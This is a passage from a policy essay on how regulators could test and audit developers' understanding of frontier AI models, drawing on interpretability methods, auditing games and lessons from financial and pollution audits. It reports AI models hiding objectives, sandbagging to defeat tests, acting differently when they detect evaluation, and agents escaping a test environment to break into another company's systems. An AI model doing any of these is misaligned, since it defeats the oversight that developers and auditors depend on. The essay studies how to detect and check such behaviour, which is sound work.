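| Bank backtest | The Basel standard sets the limit, and markets supply the results | Five exceptions in 250 days raise the charge; ten may cost the bank its model | A capital charge from the bank's own model, at the lowest multiplier |
| Profit-and-loss attribution | The Basel standard | A correlation below 0.70 or a gap above 0.12 | The desk may use the bank's model |
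| Resolution plans | Supervisors, who revise their demands after each round | Both agencies find the plan not credible, and the bank doesn't fix it | No new restrictions |
| Trial registration | The researchers | Failing to register, or switching outcomes (a negative result is not a failure) | Publication, and a more believable result |
| Design space | The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator approves it | The evidence doesn't support the proposed range | Freedom to change the process within the range |

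Researchers and drug manufacturers choose their own questions. This is reasonable because they know the most about the product and must still convince a regulator that the question matters. AI developers would have a strong incentive to choose easy questions, such as how often a model will game its grading, which they could answer fairly well from the average for other companies' models. In banking, the standard sets the question and the markets determine the answer, so the bank controls neither. An AI regulator should keep that arrangement.

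The rules for bank models and design spaces also let a firm that can't show enough knowledge keep operating, but on terms that assume it has none. The bank uses the standard formula, and the drug company keeps its settings fixed. Current AI laws have no such fallback. With one, a strict standard like Hubinger's need not work as a ban, because a regulator could fail most developers in the first year without shutting them down. The fallback for AI might be a fixed set of precautions, such as tighter limits on who can fine-tune the model and on what it may do without supervision. A developer could relax these precautions for the behaviours it had shown it could predict.

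The hard part would be setting the difference between the two tracks. If the fallback is too comfortable, developers will do what Bank of Montreal and UBS did and take the standard terms. If it is too harsh, they will fight the test itself, as European banks have done with some success. Carpenter and Ezell give one reason for optimism: drug companies usually have more products on the way, so they want the regulator to think well of them. AI developers, which release new models several times a year, are in the same position. But they also argue that drug regulation works partly because regulators know roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and know how to look for it. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, so a regulator that copied these regimes would still have to decide which behaviours a developer must be able to explain.

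## How can an explanation of a model be scored, and how well do today's explanations do?

Once a regulator has decided which behaviours a developer must explain, it has to score the explanations, and expert readers can't do this reliably on their own. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper was needed to establish that both were partly right. Researchers have therefore proposed tests that score explanations numerically, but they have tried most of these tests only on small networks.

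### Causal scrubbing

Anyone who explains a mechanism implies that some parts of the network don't matter for the behaviour in question. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this into a test. Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results and C is irrelevant. The network is reading 5, 6, 7. If the researcher is right:

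1. The examiner can replace A's activity with its activity on 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3.
2. The examiner can replace C's activity with its activity on any other input.
3. The network should still work about as well when the examiner makes all such swaps at once, picking the replacement inputs at random, and repeats this many times.

The score compares the network's loss after the swaps with its normal loss, and with its loss when someone has shuffled the correct answers:

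score = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after swaps) ÷ (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss)

Redwood tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. An account that named the three components responsible and explained what two of them depend on scored 88%. When the researchers also explained the third, the score fell to 72%, so the full account was roughly right but contained mistakes. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of how the model continues repeated sequences recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The researchers raised this to 86%, largely by letting information flow through more routes.

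That improvement points to a loophole, because each part a researcher adds to the list of things that matter leaves the examiner with fewer swaps to make. Hubinger observes in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that someone could assert that the whole model is relevant to every behaviour. This explanation permits no swaps, so it gets a perfect score, even though a developer could write it in a minute without understanding the model.

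A reply below Hubinger's post describes two remedies that Redwood was testing. One penalises larger explanations, measuring size by how much of the network's internal activity they use. The other lets an adversary restore parts that the explanation leaves out. If restoring them changes the result a lot, the explanation was incomplete.

A developer can also pass by naming the wrong feature, if it always occurs together with the right one in the test data. The model described earlier refused 94% of harmful prompts because of a few alarming words. If every harmful prompt in the data contains such a word and no harmless prompt does, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a component that detects harm from one that detects the word. The examiner would need harmful prompts without these words or harmless prompts with them.

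Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after these experiments, partly because of the low scores. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, still considered the score the most reasonable one available when he reviewed the work later. But he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and suspected that other researchers neglected the test partly because it made their explanations look bad. A regulator could prevent such neglect by making the test compulsory.

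### Charging for the length of an explanation

A size penalty needs an exchange rate. If a developer adds ten components to its explanation and gains two points of accuracy, is the explanation better or worse? The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, suggests measuring both sides in bits, the standard unit of information. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula:

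total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. It has two halves made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines them. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If an explanation implies that each output has a probability *p* of being TRUE, it leaves 256 × log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise.

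| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*p* = 0.5) | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three out of four random pairs of inputs (*p* = 0.75) | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern, so the halves tend to disagree (*p* = 0.78) | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, so the halves always disagree (*p* = 1) | 23 | 0 | 23 |

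Stating the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more, so it is hardly worth stating on its own. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it explains why the output is always TRUE: one half of the circuit gives the opposite of the other, and an OR gate with opposite inputs always gives TRUE.

A developer who listed all 256 outputs would score no better than the empty explanation, which serves as a baseline much as base rates do for a forecast. This closes the loophole in causal scrubbing. ARC accepts a list of cases as an explanation if nothing shorter exists, which seems right for a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

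The bits are hard to count. People can agree that noticing an OR instead of an AND in a 15-gate circuit counts as one bit, but there is no agreed way to count the bits in "the model refuses because it recognises a request for a weapon". Until there is, a developer could choose whichever way of counting gives its explanation the best score.

### Can a reader of the explanation predict the model?

Simulation scoring applies to explanations in ordinary language. In 2023 OpenAI used it to test explanations of individual neurons, the simple units of a network, in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what activated the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only that description to predict the neuron's activity at each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

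Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most descriptions scored poorly, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things that no short phrase describes well.

A regulator could do the same with whole behaviours. It would give an outsider the developer's explanation and some new prompts, and ask the outsider to predict what the model will do. But a well-informed outsider can often predict a model without any explanation, so the regulator needs a second outsider who doesn't see it:

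value of the explanation = score with the explanation − score without it

The developer could still fill its explanation with worked answers to likely questions. The regulator can counter this by limiting the explanation's length and choosing prompts after the developer submits it. It is harder to catch a developer who has only watched the model closely and written down how it behaves. Those notes would help a reader predict the model even if the developer did not know what caused the behavior. Simulation scoring therefore tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model, which is easier to achieve than being right about the mechanism.

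### Explanations that change when the wording does

Because single neurons are hard to describe, researchers now usually train a second network to replace part of the model. This network expresses the model's internal activity as a short list of active features, and software labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. Someone checking a request could then read labels such as "growing bacteria" or "office life" instead of raw numbers.

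Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the lists of the 20 most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. They used small open models from five families. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of features on both by the number on either, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

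| Model and type of stand-in network | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These are averages across layers. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point in the model, and a transcoder imitates one of its processing steps. In the worst case in the table, the two lists share fewer than five of 20 features. In one example, swapping in a synonym changed the main features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense, so a safety filter that relied on the labels would have let through a request about growing a pathogen.

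GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, so the stand-in network may sometimes have been reflecting real changes in GPT-2's internal activity. Ladner and Althoff also calculated the largest error that a stand-in network could make across a set of similar inputs, which they believe is the first formal guarantee of this kind for language models. They retrained one of GPT-2's stand-ins to lower this guaranteed maximum error, which fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every rewording in the set.

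Some of these models are several years old, and all are far smaller than frontier models, so the figures may not carry over. But the test needs few resources, and a developer could run it on its own explanations. If a developer's report names the features behind a refusal, the regulator should ask how many of them remain when someone rewords the request.

### Compact proofs

Mathematical proof gives a stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by trying them all. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove almost as much with far less computation.

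The researchers had a good idea of how the networks did the task. Each network has a single attention head, a component that controls how much each part of the input is used. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. The researchers used this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies of varying length. Each strategy uses a network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its true accuracy.

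| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate pathways, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Take a further shortcut, with a crude limit on the errors | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

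The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantees get worse because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the most damage it could. A developer who claims that everything matters must check every input, and the length of the proof reveals the bluff, while one who claims that hardly anything matters gets a short proof but a useless guarantee.

Proofs can also help settle disputes. In the disagreement that Lan and colleagues describe, the third paper offered a more detailed explanation, which gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

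The method also penalizes good explanations. Even a nearly complete account leaves small errors that look like noise. These probably cancel out in practice, but it is difficult to prove that they can't add up to a large error, and the worst case grows as more components interact. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to longer-range use of the method. ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run for the same reason.

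People also had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a stand-in network that describes many layers of a model with one set of features. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained a crosscoder with a penalty for this. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the performance that the full set recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But the guarantees for the whole model, which had only 33 million weights, were still vacuous, meaning they ruled nothing out.

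A developer can't fake a valid proof, but it can choose to prove something easy, such as "picks the largest number", which has an exact definition. A regulator that accepted proofs would therefore have to write the statement to be proved itself. Nobody knows how to do that for most behaviours that worry the public. For example, "never gives dangerous advice" has no exact definition.

### Estimates that have to match sampling

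ARC's alternative doesn't require certainty. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but they expect it, because they know of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming that their parts are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. Its estimates for the networks that find the largest number came much closer to their real accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

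To judge such estimates, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) compares them with the obvious method of running the model on random inputs and taking the average. With *N* runs, that average has an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single run divided by *N*. ARC's standard, slightly simplified, is:

- time allowed: about *N* × the time of one run
- (estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of one run ÷ *N*

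Suppose a model refuses 94% of requests of some kind. The variance of one run is 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.0564. For *N* = 1,000, the estimate would have to come within √(0.0564 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points, of the true rate in the time it takes to run the model 1,000 times.

The estimate must also be mechanistic, which roughly means that it can't assume unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. If a program tries 100 inputs and the model refuses all of them, sampling suggests a refusal rate of 100%. A mechanistic method can count only those 100 refusals, and it must find a reason in the network's structure before estimating the rest. This restriction separates the test from the forecasts of outputs discussed earlier, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so a regulator would find it hard to enforce a rule that depends on the word.

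A developer could cheat by simply writing the true average into the explanation, and ARC's first version of the standard allowed this. The revised version splits the input into two parts, sets one to a random value, and requires an estimate of the average over the other. For example, a developer would have to estimate the refusal rate for a randomly chosen topic. The developer could not write down the answers for every topic, because the explanation is not allowed to be much longer than the model.

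Success would greatly reduce the testing needed to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows what the conditions are, and that they are independent, can estimate each probability separately with a few million runs in total and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting for the catastrophe to occur in testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

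So far ARC has succeeded mainly with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) passed a statistical summary of the inputs through the network layer by layer, without running any examples. With the same amount of compute, their squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, it estimated to within 30% the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, which that many samples would almost always miss.

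Wu and colleagues' guarantees don't extend to trained networks, and models get their abilities from training. AIcrowd, which is running a 2026 contest with ARC to improve these methods, calls the trained case "remarkably hard". One of ARC's researchers admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find learned structure and use it in an estimate.

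ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which may be as long and as obscure as the model, so a developer could one day pass a disclosure test with a file that software produced and no employee understood. By the working definition, such a developer could predict its model and perhaps say what would change it, but nobody there could explain it. That may be good enough for safety, but the rule would have tested the developer's software and not its staff. A legislature should decide in advance whether that is acceptable.

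### Removing training data

Hubinger suggests fixing a fault only by deleting training data, which avoids the question of how to read an explanation. The examiner finds a behaviour, which could be harmless, such as frequent use of a certain phrase. The developer says which data caused it, retrains the model without that data, and shows that the behaviour is gone. Adding new examples doesn't count, because a developer can use them to train away most specific faults without knowing what caused them.

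A developer could cheat on this test in at least two ways. It could delete everything remotely connected with the fault, so the examiner should limit how much data the developer may remove and check that the model's other behaviours survive. The developer could also delete different batches of data, retraining each time, until one worked. Retraining a frontier model costs too much for that, but it also costs too much for the test to be run at all. Hubinger was also unsure whether passing would be necessary or sufficient for understanding.

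Methods that estimate each example's influence on a model may provide a test that needs less compute. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used them to find mislabelled examples, and a robotics project that got the best results in its field after keeping only 33% of the original training data. A regulator could let developers run the deletion test on a smaller model trained on a sample of the same data. Passing would show that the developer can trace behaviour to data at that scale, but the result might not hold for the full model, particularly for abilities that appear only in large models.

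### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. The examiner knows the right answer, which is a great advantage over most tests of interpretability.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which four teams had three days to find a language model's hidden objective. Its researchers had trained the model to do whatever was believed to score well with the reward models used in training, even where this made its answers worse. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using a mixture of interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

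The UK's AI Security Institute had less encouraging results later that year with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. The sandbagging models imitated weaker models well enough to defeat behavioural tests. Tools that looked inside the models were more promising but made mistakes. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, sometimes with a single correct example, but it also improved some honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

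AuditBench, a 2026 successor, turned the idea into a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigated the models and did best with tools that only let it question them, though some tools for examining their internals also helped. This is a reason not to make developers use interpretability merely because it sounds more like understanding.

Hubinger objects that auditing games test a team's tools. A team passes by finding differences among models that somebody else prepared, which shows that its methods work but is little evidence that it understands the model it sells. The planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, since researchers usually add it with a brief period of extra training. And a team that finds one flaw cannot show that it would have found the others.

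A regulator could still use these games to judge how far to trust a method. A developer's statement that "we searched the model's internals and found no hidden objective" is much more credible if the same staff, with the same tools, recently found eight out of ten planted objectives. The regulator could bring the game closer to the developer's own product by having a third party secretly alter some copies of that product. Staff who know the model well should notice the difference sooner than outsiders with identical tools.

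### How well developers understand their models now

Of the three abilities in the working definition, developers are furthest behind on explanation. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 will solve a high proportion of maths problems generated from a simple recipe, but nobody can work out that proportion by analysing how the model works, so they have to run it on the problems and count.

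Christiano contrasts this with physics and mathematics, where people who find a surprising regularity have nearly always explained it eventually. He thinks neural networks differ only in being far more complex. He is less sure that anyone can find the explanations with reasonable effort, and puts the chance at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers redundant. Since he has chosen to work on the problem, his estimates are unlikely to be too pessimistic.

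Developers are better at predicting what a model will do, as OpenAI's simulations of deployment showed, but they mostly do so by running the model or extending trends. They have mixed success at saying what would change a model. They constantly change behaviour through further training, and Orgad and colleagues note that alignment still relies on this and on choosing data, with little help from understanding how the model works. When researchers compared ways of steering a model towards a chosen topic or style, prompting and training often worked better than methods based on interpretability.

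Researchers have made real progress in using interpretability to investigate particular suspicions. For its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in 2025, Anthropic looked for internal activity connected with the model recognising that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. This showed that the activity affected the model's behaviour, and a regulator would learn considerably more from that than from a benchmark score. The researchers did not have, or claim to have, a full account of why the model behaved well.

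Models' written reasoning has become harder to monitor, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's disclosures showed. A developer that explained its last model well may therefore be less able to explain its next one.

Interpretability also has no agreed way to tell whether it is improving. Orgad and colleagues point out that it lacks the benchmarks that new methods must beat in most of machine learning. Lan and colleagues warn that different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. They recommend basic checks, which a regulator could require today, including running the same method on a network with random weights. If the method finds an equally convincing explanation there, the original explanation probably reflects the method more than the model.

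No developer can give a full account of how a frontier model works, but one might be able to explain a specific behaviour. For example, a developer might name an internal cause of one kind of refusal and correctly predict what happens when an examiner suppresses that cause on prompts the developer hasn't seen. Some developers could probably do this for a few behaviours now, and a regulator could use their failures on the rest to identify which of their explanations to disbelieve.

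## What can an auditor's spot check show?

A developer's report on a frontier model may contain hundreds of claims, and an auditor may need days to check just one. Auditors in other fields deal with this through spot checks, in which they pick some items without warning and examine only those. A small sample will usually expose a developer that is often wrong, but it will probably miss a single lie.

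### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a share *f* of the claims are false and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being true, so the chance that they are all true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and:

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
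| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The length of the report hardly matters, since 59 checks do about as well on 5,000 claims as on 500. The auditor's skill matters more. If 5% of claims are false and the auditor recognises only half of the false ones, the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59 to have the same chance of catching one.

The regulator also has to decide how many errors to allow. Suppose 2% of an informed developer's claims are false, through honest mistakes, and 20% of an uninformed developer's are. If the auditor checks 14 claims and fails any developer with an error, the informed developer passes 75% of the time and the uninformed one 4%. With 59 checks and still no errors allowed, the informed developer passes only 30% of the time. If the regulator allows up to three errors in 59, the informed developer passes 97% of the time and the uninformed one about 0.1%.

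These figures hold only if the auditor chooses which claims to check. If 40 of 200 claims are false and the developer chooses which 14 to show, it can pick the ones it has checked most carefully. Advance notice creates a similar problem. A developer that learns of the selection a week ahead can rerun the tests for those 14 claims, correct any mistakes and leave the rest alone. If it learns of the selection only when the auditor arrives, it has to be ready to defend all 200.

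Random sampling can easily miss a single serious falsehood. Suppose 199 of the 200 claims are true, and the false one is that the developer monitors all internal use of its model. An auditor who checks 59 claims has about a 30% chance of picking the false one, and would have to check 190 for a 95% chance. The auditor should therefore check every claim on which the safety conclusion depends, and sample the others. The developer could also leave an awkward fact out of the report, so the auditor should draw some items from raw records such as test logs.

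The example also assumes that uninformed developers make more false claims, which may not be true for simple measurements such as refusal rates. To test understanding, the auditor could change one condition behind each sampled claim, such as the language of the prompts, and ask the developer to predict the new result before anyone runs the test.

### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A sample is useless if the auditor doesn't report what it shows. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must file a yearly audit of their emissions. The factories chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type studied, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings. In one comparison, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate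 matter, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
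- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard, and many of these were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reforms cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

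The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

Back-checks should work even better on AI models than on factories. A second team can rerun the same test on the same version of a model, whereas pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings may differ. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier model, while dozens of firms audited the plants in the Gujarat sample.

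Illinois will require developers to hire their own auditors, which resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. Developers already pay for outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which means Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

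### Who inspects the auditors?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a permanent US body that spot-checks financial auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. An audit can have this problem even if the company's accounts are right, and the inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files but not the company's own books.

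Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits inspected in 2025. These professional auditors had detailed standards and decades of practice, which AI auditors don't have.

The inspectors combine targeted and random selection. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a review of 64 audits, of which the inspectors chose 48 because they seemed risky and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four. All eight deficient audits were among the 48. This suggests that the inspectors judged risk well, but two years earlier four of the 15 deficient audits had come from outside the risky group. Random selection therefore helps catch problems that the inspectors' idea of risk misses. But 12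 audits are too few to show much about the rest of a firm's work. Even if 22% of all KPMG's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them.

The Big Four firms' combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). The profession's own Center for Audit Quality sees the falling rates as a sign of progress.

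CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the inspector may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone explains the last drop, but calls its own explanation speculative. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges secret. If a legislature creates a similar inspector for AI auditors, it should require the inspector to publish how many draft findings it withdrew, and why.

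### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few weeks of sending prompts to years of monitoring inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust an audit's conclusion. The costs are the paper's own very rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape | Cost |
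|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, safety cases and staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure" | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
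| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, with records of how the company uses its computing power | "The company has made no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks built into the hardware, several independent teams and surprise inspections | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat" | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

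Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They wrote in January 2026, when some assessments had already reached AAL-1, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year if companies invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but they thought these might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, with heavy investment.

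An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative of the rest. But the developer supplies the list from which the auditor samples, so the auditor cannot select a model that is missing from it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can accurately describe a company's best-known product while missing a riskier model that only its staff use. An AAL-3 auditor could look for such a model by comparing the company's total computing power with what its declared projects used.

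None of the four levels measures understanding of the model. At AAL-3, the auditors would do their own interpretability research and might come to understand the model better than its developer does. If a legislature wants to know how well the developer understands the model, it has to add that question to the audit.

### How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to the model, and companies resist because they fear exposing trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much that access helps compared with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources on three tasks.

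| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of the auditing network | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 weights | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 weights | Access to internal activity, especially in the early layers |
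| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 weights | Access to one internal layer, with little gain from more |

The swapping task shows why query access alone can be insufficient. Suppose a lender's model treats women unfairly. Whenever the auditor submits a woman's application, the lender could secretly return the model's answer for a similar man. The answers would look fair however many applications the auditor submitted. An auditor who also sees the model's internal activity is much more likely to notice that the activity doesn't fit the application.

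An auditor with only query access also can't remove a model's safeguards, so they can't tell what the model would do if someone else removed them. To test a developer's claim that a certain component causes refusals, the auditor has to be able to switch that component off. A rule that requires explanations of a model's internals must therefore give auditors access to those internals.

However, more access isn't always worth the effort. On the fairness task, allowing more queries could have made up for much of what the auditor lost when a company refused to open its model. On kinds of lies the auditing networks had not trained on, deeper access sometimes made them less accurate, while using a larger network still helped. Most of the audited models were tiny, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor doesn't. The exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models,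 but a regulator can still use the general finding and start by asking what each claim would take to check.

In practice, investigators sometimes cannot even query the model. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, so OpenAI knew what they would ask before they arrived.

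### Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. The first, in October 2025, was a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against the people using it. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without redactions, obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. According to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the claims. Anthropic acknowledged that some matters became clear only because of METR's questions, and that the work sped up changes in its practices.

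In early 2026, METR (2026) received the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly.

The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026, over another Anthropic report's section on the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or less capable models automating AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that its survey evidence was weak. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

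This is some of the best evidence that outside review can catch a fluent but poorly supported argument. It doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusion was false, or that its staff knew no more than they had written. These reviews were also only partly spot checks, because METR chose the questions but relied largely on Anthropic for the evidence. An auditor who could pick test logs at random would depend less on the developer's good faith.

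Such reviews are also voluntary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking them. The trust that helps oversee the company could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report, but had not when the blogger Zvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer that can choose each time whether to invite a reviewer can avoid one when it expects criticism.

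### Who decides what the auditor may publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals.

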